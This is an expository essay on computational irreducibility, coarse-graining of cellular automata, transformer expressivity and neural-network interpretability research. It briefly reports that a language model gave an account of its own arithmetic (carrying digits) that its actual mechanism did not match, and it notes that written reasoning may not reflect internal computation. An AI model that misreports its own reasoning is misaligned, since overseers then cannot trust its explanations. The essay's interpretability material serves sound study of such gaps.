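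Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30's pattern can both end up repeating. The argument is easiest to follow for two neighbouring columns. A cell, its right-hand neighbour and the cell below it determine its left-hand neighbour, so two neighbouring columns determine the next column to the left, then the one after that, and so on.

If both columns repeated from some row onwards, every column to their left would repeat from that row too, with the same cycle. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than one cycle and then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, which a repeating column can't do. Running Rule 30 for longer could never have proved that the two columns don't both end up repeating, because they might always have started to repeat later.

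## What an observer with little computing power can still predict

People rarely need to know every detail of a process. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because pressure and temperature follow their own laws. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables and a simpler rule. Finding the exact later states of an irreducible process takes about as much work as running it, but a coarse-grained version may be easy to predict.

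### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N neighbouring cells.
2. Choose a projection, which is a table that turns each of the 2ᴺ possible block patterns into the colour of a single coarse cell. Some patterns have to share a colour, so the projection loses information.
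3. Look for a new rule that updates the coarse cells directly, with one step of the new rule standing for N steps of the original.

The attempt succeeds if, for every starting row x, running the original rule A for N steps and then applying the projection P gives the same coarse row as applying P first and then running the new rule B for one step. In symbols, P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)). Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted no approximations and excluded projections that give every pattern the same colour.

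One of their examples is Rule 146, whose pattern looks random. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if the middle one is white and exactly one of the other two is black. The cells can be grouped into blocks of three, with a coarse cell counted as black only if its whole block is black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. The coarse cells therefore follow Rule 128, because each is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier.

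Rule 128 has an easy shortcut, because a solid black region loses one cell at each end in every step. Solid black regions shrink the same way under Rule 146, so someone who sees 2,001 black cells in a row knows that the middle one will still be black after 1,000 steps.

This prediction is exact, but the coarse description leaves out nearly everything else. In a random starting row, one block in 8 is all black on average. That share falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The coarse row soon becomes almost entirely white, and a white cell means only that its block is not all black.

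### Which rules they could coarse-grain

In a longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), describe how they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They also tried some automata with more colours. How much the coarse version can predict varies a great deal:

| Automaton | Cells per block | Coarse description | What it predicts |
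|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | whether the whole block is black | how solid black regions shrink |
| Rule 184 | 2 | how many cells in the block are black | where traffic is jammed |
| Rule 110 | 5 | whether the block is 01010 | that this block never appears later |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton | 2 | one of four colours | where three kinds of lasting structure are |

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives three coarse colours, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. These three colours follow an exact rule of their own, although the original rule is not defined in terms of jams.

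Israeli and Goldenfeld call Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, which is a looser standard than Zwirn's definition. It was the only elementary rule they knew to have been proved universal. They coarse-grained it to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. Rule 110 can't produce the pattern 01010, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. A coarse cell is black only if it represents 01010, so every coarse cell is white after the starting row. This prediction is always right but useless for almost any purpose, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

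Albert and Culik's 14-colour automaton, which can emulate every other cellular automaton, is a better example. Its designers left some entries in its rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in by letting the cell keep its colour. The resulting automaton has a coarse version in which nothing ever changes, so anyone can predict where its lasting structures will be. A universal automaton can therefore have large-scale features that are easy to predict and worth knowing.

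### What coarse-graining throws away

Some details of an automaton's state have no lasting effect on its behaviour. Under Rule 146, certain six-cell patterns always lead to the same later rows as certain others, so merging them cuts the number of block patterns from 64 to 62 without changing the long-term behaviour. With blocks of 11 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 652 of the 2,048 patterns. But merging patterns this way can't turn a complicated rule into a simple one, because the coarse version still has to reproduce all of the original's long-term behaviour.

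Going from Rule 146 to Rule 128 also discards details that affect Rule 146's future. Changing one mixed block to another can alter the later pattern over an area that keeps growing, while the coarse row stays exactly the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that a complex rule can become a simple one only by losing information of this kind.

### The 16 rules that resisted

Exact coarse-grainings are surprisingly common, given that a projection has to work for every possible combination of three neighbouring blocks. With two-cell blocks, about a third of the elementary rules had one, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain that the rule table for blocks is highly structured because all of it, however large, follows from the original table of eight entries.

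They suspect that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. Part of their evidence comes from counting patterns that never appear, as with Rule 110, so many of those coarse-grainings could be trivial. A test designed to exclude trivial cases showed a similar trend, but they haven't proved the conjecture.

The 16 rules that they couldn't coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them with left and right or black and white swapped. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later looked for coarse-grainings between elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. Seven-cell blocks have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections onto two colours. Instead of trying each one, their program filled in projections bit by bit and discarded any partial projection as soon as it broke a condition.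 They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules. They knew of no general way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

### Information that only some observers can use

Israeli and Goldenfeld started with the process and looked for a simpler description of it. Other researchers start with a bounded observer, a human or machine predictor with a fixed limit on computation, and ask how much it can get out of the data.

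Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory does not account for the work of extracting information. By its measure, intercepted messages can contain a great deal of information about an enemy's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure called V-information that counts only the information a given observer can use.

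Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and p is the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurs. The observer's surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. It is 0 bits if they were certain of the outcome, 1 bit if they gave it a probability of ½ and 3 bits if they gave it ⅛. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer can use.

- H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves when predicting Y without seeing X.
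- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise when the method can use X.
- The V-information from X to Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), the amount by which seeing X helps.

For example, let X be two coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, and let Y be their parity. The V-information is 0 bits for an observer who can use only one digit, since one digit reveals nothing about the parity, and 1 bit for an observer who can combine both. If somebody else works out the parity and writes it down, the V-information for the weaker observer also rises to 1 bit.

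In Shannon's theory, processing data can never add information about something else. Xu and colleagues show that processing can add usable information, as decryption does. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for physics, that transforming data can reveal structure that was already there but that an observer with limited computing power could not detect.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

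V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much they have to learn to do it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure both. Their definitions start with all the programs that can assign a probability to any possible value of the data X within a time limit T. Among these, P* is the program with the smallest total of:

- its own length in bits, |P|; and
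- its average surprise at the data, E[log₂ 1/P(X)], which is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict.

The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of that program, and it measures the structure that an observer with time T can find. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the average surprise that remains, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

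Suppose the data are a million binary digits. A 100-bit program that treats every digit as a coin toss leaves a million bits of surprise, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit program that uses some patterns in the digits leaves 700,000 bits, for a total of 750,000. If no other program has a lower total, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000. But if the longer program exceeds the time limit, the observer has to use the short one, and the data look completely random.

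Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, allows a program to run for any length of time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the program and the seed reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator is cryptographically secure, its output has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time observer without the seed.

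Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers train neural networks on the data instead. They estimate a network's program length from how much information it takes in during training, which can be far less than the size of its weights. The results depend on the type of network and how well it trains.

### Three rules, three kinds of data

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on three elementary cellular automata. Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers estimated epiplexity and entropy for a test set of 100 million tokens, where each token was one cell of a later row.

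| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the networks soon predicted almost perfectly | low | low |
| 30 | they made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | they kept improving slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of the colour its left neighbour had one step earlier. After 48 steps, the pattern has its original colours and has moved 48 cells to the right, so there is little to learn. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel across a regular background and collide, which gives a network plenty to learn even if it can't predict every cell.

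Running Rule 30 on 64 cells for 48 steps takes 3,072 cell updates, which a person could do in under an hour at one update a second. Doing this for every row in the test set would take about 5 billion updates, far fewer than the operations the networks used. Under the strict definition, Rule 30's output should therefore have almost no entropy at the same time limit, because a short, fast program predicts it perfectly. The high entropy estimate shows that these networks didn't find that program when they had to give the last row directly. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one type of network as a source of error and think such errors usually make little difference, but the difference is large for Rule 30.

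### When the short rule is too expensive

Rule 54 also has a short program that predicts it exactly. In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that had to predict a row 64 steps ahead directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. The most successful networks in the second group wrote every fourth row until they reached the last. The researchers counted the extra rows toward both the time and the description length.

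With little computing power, the direct networks did better. As the researchers allowed more, these networks predicted better and their epiplexity rose. Above a certain threshold, the networks that wrote out every fourth row did better. The total description length and the epiplexity both dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short exact rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. The time limit included training, so the threshold reflects the computation needed to learn the rule as well as to run it.

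Finzi and colleagues think that below the threshold, the direct networks learned to recognise more and more of Rule 54's moving patterns and the results of their collisions. The rise in epiplexity fits this account, but it shows only that the networks were learning more structure, not what that structure was.

The coarse-graining Israeli and Goldenfeld mention for Rule 54 is the trivial one to Rule 0. Their method required exact predictions from fixed blocks of cells. A network that is allowed to make mistakes and can follow patterns as they move may find much more that is useful.

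A short program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far too long. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while the network of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that a player with limited time needs this extra information because they can't finish running the short program.

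They consider the cellular automaton experiment unusual because researchers rarely have enough computing power to run the exact rule behind natural data. A simulation of the physics that produced text or images could perhaps replace much of what a network learns from them, but no real observer could run that simulation.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People who watch the game soon notice objects that are not part of these rules. A block is a square of four live cells that never changes. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

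Someone who knows how gliders move in the Game of Life can predict, without updating a single cell, that a glider will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal after 4,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. To predict a crowded board, they would also need to know many other objects, how fast each one moves and what happens when they collide. That catalogue is much longer than the rules of the game, but using it can take far less work than applying the rules to every cell at every step.

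Finzi and colleagues formally define this kind of emergence by comparing a slower observer with a faster one. The two need programs of about the same length to predict one step of the process, but to predict many steps, the slower observer needs a longer program, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. The researchers expect the Game of Life to meet this definition, because larger boards have room for more kinds of object, but they haven't proved it.

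The shortest description of a process may be of little use to someone who lacks the computing power to run it. A longer description that uses different concepts may be more useful to them. For example, the concept of a glider in a cellular automaton doesn't correspond to any one cell or step, and the cells that make up a glider change as it moves, yet people can use the concept to make correct predictions. People's concepts for a machine could likewise be useful without matching the steps of its calculation, as long as people can use them to predict what they want to know.

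### When a coarse description is missing or not enough

A useful coarse description may not exist. For Rule 30, neither exhaustive searches over small blocks nor the networks in the 48-step experiment found one. A good description may also fail in rare cases. One stray live cell in a glider's path can destroy the glider, and a prediction that ignored that cell may then be wrong over a growing part of the board.

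Sometimes only statistical predictions are possible. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, and had it predict so far ahead that a tiny initial error would grow by a factor of about ten trillion. The model predicted almost as well without the starting state as with it. It had learned roughly how often the system visits each region, which is useful for estimating long-run averages but not for predicting where a particular run will end up.

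A description can also be completely accurate but leave out what someone needs to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which every cell holds both a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other. Anyone can predict the digits by ignoring the letters, but this doesn't help someone who needs to know the letters.

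## Whether trained neural networks have shortcuts

Nobody designs the computation inside a trained network, so it may have no simple description. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that it usually doesn't. He thinks training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right answers, and that these are typically irreducible. If so, people could follow a network step by step but couldn't expect a general account of how it works. His evidence comes from very small machines, and the networks that researchers have analyzed only partly fit his view.

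### Rule arrays

Wolfram wanted a learning machine simple enough to draw, so he used a rule array, a cellular automaton in which each cell at each step follows one of two rules. These choices take the place of a network's weights. His first example uses Rule 146 and Rule 4. Rule 4 makes a cell black only if the cell directly above it is black and that cell's neighbours are white.

He trained the array to turn a single black cell into a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps:

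1. Switch one randomly chosen rule in the array.
2. Run the array and see how long the pattern lasts.
3. Undo the switch if the result is further from 50 than before.
4. Repeat until the pattern lasts 50 steps.

An engineer could solve this problem by using Rule 4 everywhere except for a single Rule 146, placed in the black cell's column at the step when the pattern should end. Under Rule 4, a lone black cell stays black forever, while Rule 146 turns it white. Random switching reliably finds arrays that work, but it normally misses this one. Most of the arrays it finds produce tangled patterns that die out at the right step for no reason anyone could state, and the patterns differ from run to run.

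Wolfram saw the same thing in harder tasks. He trained an array to compute a function of one number, using the position of a black cell in the first row as the input and its position in the last row as the output. After 50,000 random changes, the array came close to computing the function, but he could find no mechanism in it. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of from shaped bricks, so that the only explanation of the wall's pattern is that those stones happened to fit.

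He infers from this that a system must be computationally reducible for people to know in advance what it will do, and that such a system cannot make the fullest use of computation. He thinks machine learning probably could not have had its present successes if people had restricted it to computations they could understand.

Wolfram holds in *Can AI Solve Science?* that even an irreducible process always contains "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that people can predict with limited effort. The shrinking black regions of Rule 146 are one example. Large networks have some pockets too, such as the smooth fall in their errors during training. But Wolfram doubts that the pockets in a network will reveal what people want to know about how it processes information.

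He also tested whether a network could find such pockets. He trained one with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour, then had it continue new patterns. It usually predicted the simple parts correctly but the complicated parts only roughly. This suggests that when a network predicts well, its task contains some regularity. People may be able to find the same regularity even if the network's steps look messy.

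### Messy and irreducible are different things

Wolfram didn't prove that his trained arrays are irreducible. He expects it because they look complicated, and looks can mislead. For example, he found the smallest arrays of AND and XOR gates that compute Rule 30's update for one cell, and they have no obvious structure. He also built a readable array from a formula, but it was considerably larger, even compared with arrays that random changes had found. The formula itself is short:

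new cell = left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right)

Someone given one of the messy arrays could try all eight possible inputs and write down this formula. They would then know exactly what the array computes, but not what each gate contributes. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, but the example shows that a tangled mechanism can compute a simple function.

The training method also affects how tangled the mechanism is. On a similar survival task, Wolfram started from a uniform array, tried every possible change at each step and made the best one. Training then followed what he calls a very "mechanical" route to a solution. The same method got stuck when he used it to learn the function of one number, so it doesn't always work. Random switching doesn't favour tidy solutions, but other kinds of training might.

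Zwirn's definition of irreducibility is also difficult to apply to trained networks, because it covers processes that can continue for any number of steps, such as Rule 30. A 50-row rule array stops after its last row, and a network stops after its last layer. The description of such a computation can be very long, but the computation has no arbitrarily late states that a shortcut could reach.

### One pass through a transformer

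A transformer with 7 billion parameters typically has about 32 layers. Within those layers, clerks could do most of the 14 billion operations for each token in parallel. For example, adding up 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds, because adding in pairs halves how many numbers are left each round. By a rough count, the whole pass takes about 4,000 rounds, so at ten seconds a round, around a hundred million clerks could finish in 11 hours. No number of clerks could compute a million rows of Rule 30 that quickly if each row has to wait for the one before.

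Complexity theorists have made this limit precise using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written reasoning inside TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial to go beyond TC⁰. Adding layers works much better, since a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is probably enough.

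Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. If theorists are right that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can predict Rule 110 in one pass for every width and number of steps. This limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and a network with a hundred layers can still do a fair amount of work in sequence. But the limit makes long irreducible computations a poor model of a single pass, which is hard to understand mainly because so many things happen at once.

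### Written reasoning and agent runs

Language models can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back. To predict Rule 110, a model can write out each row and use it to write the next. Each token requires another pass through all the layers, so a 32-layer model writing a chain of 10,000 tokens applies 320,000 layers in sequence.

The number of written steps matters a great deal:

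| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| none | problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | recognise any pattern that a finite automaton can |
| unlimited | simulate any Turing machine |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the third from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and the last from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Experiments agree with the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports tests of transformers on four arithmetic problems. Three of the problems are inherently serial, and for those the transformers could express the correct function only with a chain of thought.

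*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which the model must follow a chain of links. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can always give the answer at once, but a single-layer transformer can solve the task by writing out the links one by one.

Most of these theorems are about what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on any trained transformer, regardless of training method. Without the content of its chain of thought, the model can't be more accurate than the best shallow circuit for the task. If the chain makes it more accurate than that, later tokens in the chain must depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs require more of these dependent steps. The paper concludes that all the serial work happens in the chain.

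Wolfram's worry applies much better to long reasoning and to agents that work for hours than to a single forward pass. A transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, so the time hierarchy theorem rules out a general method for skipping far ahead in what it writes. Whether a particular run has a shortcut depends on the task. If Rule 30 is irreducible, someone who asks a model to write out a million rows of it can't learn the last row with much less work than running the rule requires. The same would be true if a person wrote out the rows, so the difficulty doesn't come from machine learning.

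A large advantage of reasoning in text is that people can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down, and suggests that chains of thought may be easier to interpret when less of this computation happens between tokens. But a model can write an explanation that doesn't match its internal computation, so people still need ways to examine the forward passes themselves.

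### Addition on a circle

In a few cases, researchers have recovered a network's method almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* how small transformers do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock. The networks had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle.

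*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. Each number a becomes an angle wa, where w is a whole number of full turns divided by p. The network uses several values of w, called key frequencies. For each one, it does the following:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. It combines them to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
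   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from a similar identity. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The final step is easy to check on a clock. Let a = 9, b = 7 and w = 30 degrees, so the two angles are 270 and 210 degrees. The cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and −0.5. Step 2 gives −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock.

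With one frequency, the answers on either side of 4 score almost as well as 4 does. A second frequency of 150 degrees separates them:

| Possible answer | Score at 30° | Score at 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1. Extra frequencies matter even more for larger p. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) uses p = 113, where a single frequency of 1/113 of a turn would give the neighbouring answers a score of 0.998. The same paper says Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence of a "completely understandable algorithm". The algorithm fits on half a page, while a table of all the sums for p = 113 would have 12,769 entries.

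Nanda and colleagues found that these networks first memorised their training examples, then gradually built up the circular method alongside, and finally removed the memorised answers. Early in training, a network was therefore close to a lookup table. Wolfram's random switching has no such clean-up phase. By contrast, the networks in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a follow-up on related tasks, were trained with weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero. This may be part of the reason that such networks drop the memorised answers once those answers are no longer needed.

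As Wolfram observed, networks can also learn different methods for the same task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers trained on modular addition use either the "Clock" method above or a "Pizza" method. Nobody had designed the Pizza method, but people can understand it too, and both methods have short descriptions.

Modular addition is a favourable case, though, because researchers chose a task with a simple mathematical structure and knew the right answers beforehand. Few people could write an equally short description of what a language model has to learn in order to continue an arbitrary page of text.

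### Circuit tracing in a working language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a more general method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the method works:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of up to 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Only about 235 of these are active on an average token.
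2. Give the model a prompt and record which features are active and how strongly each one affects later features and the output.
3. Discard the features and connections that have little influence, and group similar features by hand.
4. Test the resulting diagram by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes an approximate sum: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another set uses only the last digits, and in effect stores the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

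The tests mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But when they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. They warn against reading too much into such numbers.

The last-digit features also work outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found one active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. One description of this feature therefore covers many situations, which is what people want from a pocket of reducibility.

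When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this method, which people learn at school.

The explanation of even this sum is less compact than the diagram suggests. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent in additions of two-digit numbers. That is fewer than the 10,000 entries in a complete table of those sums, but many more than the 100 one-digit sums and the rule for carrying that a child needs. People can follow the model's method because researchers have grouped thousands of features into a few kinds.

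### How much circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They conclude that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully.

Shorter diagrams explain less. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared diagrams of different sizes by a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important features a diagram accounts for:

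| Features and other nodes in the diagram | Completeness (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement features also reproduce the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer model on prompts where it was right but not very confident. When they replaced its neurons with the largest set of features, its most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. For a single prompt, they fill this gap with error terms that make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret those terms.

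The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. In one test, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The diagram showed that it answered "B" because certain features marked B as the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised that 1945 was right. By April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna had announced public tools that extend circuit tracing to attention (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026).

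### Training networks to be simpler

Another approach, which directly tests Wolfram's trade-off, is to train a network to be easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

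They then set 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network's units frozen at their average values, so that those units could not respond to the input. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

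One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, so the model writes the matching mark. Anyone could run this circuit by hand in a few minutes, so it meets Lipton's standard for that one choice.

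A second circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so the same nesting gives a lower average in a longer list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, which is less than one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The short description of the circuit let people predict errors before seeing them, even in networks they had not taken apart.

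Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models with the same ability. At that ratio, a model that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, and they had picked those three because the circuits looked simple.

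Wolfram is right that making networks understandable involves a tradeoff, but it looks different from the one he describes, in which understandable systems can't use the full power of computation. In OpenAI's experiments, making a model sparser at a fixed size reduced its ability. But when the researchers made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. Some of the inefficiency of sparse networks also comes from software and training methods that suit dense ones, which Gao and colleagues think people can improve.

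It is unclear how far this can go. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, at most about a hundredth of the number in a 7-billion-parameter model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet".

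### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit for one task can look simple because it leaves out everything else its parts do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether people can describe what a single weight does across all of a model's training data. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short descriptions of those places, such as "words that introduce speech".

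The researchers tested a description on new text by restoring the weight only in the places the description picked out. This had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. They also rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15% |
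| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had reliable descriptions. But most nonzero weights had none, even though these models were built to be understood. These descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, which someone could know without knowing what the weight contributes. The low figures for dense models are weaker evidence than they seem, because superposition spreads each feature over many weights, so a single weight may be the wrong thing to describe.

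### What a failed search shows

Researchers chose most of their successful cases because they were simple, or reported them because they worked. These cases show that some trained networks contain computations with short descriptions, but not how common such computations are. Even the figure of a quarter from circuit tracing depends on which prompts the researchers tried and which explanations they found satisfying.

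The failures are just as hard to interpret. When circuit tracing doesn't explain how a model answers a multiple-choice question, this is partly because the method leaves out how attention works. A better tool might explain the same answer, much as Plouffe's method for π provided a shortcut that people had assumed didn't exist. But Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

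A trained network could lack a short description without being computationally irreducible. Suppose a network has memorised ten million unrelated facts, such as people's dates of birth. Like a telephone directory, it would have high Kolmogorov complexity, but it would not need a long chain of steps to produce any of them. A large language model may be partly like this, with millions of fairly simple features and no overall plan that connects them.

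Wolfram could then be right that nobody will find a general account of how such a network works, but wrong about the reason. The reason matters in practice because people can divide a long list among themselves and look up only the part they need, whereas nobody can skip to the end of an irreducible process.

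## The cost of finding an explanation and the cost of checking one

An explanation of a neural network takes three separate kinds of work. Somebody has to find it, somebody has to check that it is right, and the person who wants to understand the network has to use it. OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks, for example, took about a day to interpret but takes only minutes to run. A machine can find an explanation and often check it, but it can't understand the network on a person's behalf.

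Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku, but some explanations are hard even to check.

### Questions about a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured how hard it is for a computer to explain a model's answer. Their models take a row of yes-or-no inputs and answer yes or no. They considered several questions that someone might ask about such a model:

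- **Smallest change:** what is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to change to get a different answer?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Count:** if some inputs are fixed, for how many settings of the others does the model answer yes?

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has at least 6 points. A steady job is worth 4 points, savings 3, a house 2 and a guarantor 1. An applicant with a job, savings and a house has 9 points. Losing the job would leave them with 5, so the smallest change that reverses the decision is to one input. The job and the savings are a smallest sufficient reason, because together they give 7 points and no single item gives 6. If the bank knows only that someone has a job, six of the eight combinations of the other three items lead to approval.

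The bank uses a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. In a linear model of any size, it is easy to find the fewest inputs that must change to flip the answer. A person can sort the inputs by how much each supports the current answer, then change them in that order until the answer flips. This method doesn't work for a network with several layers, because the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others.

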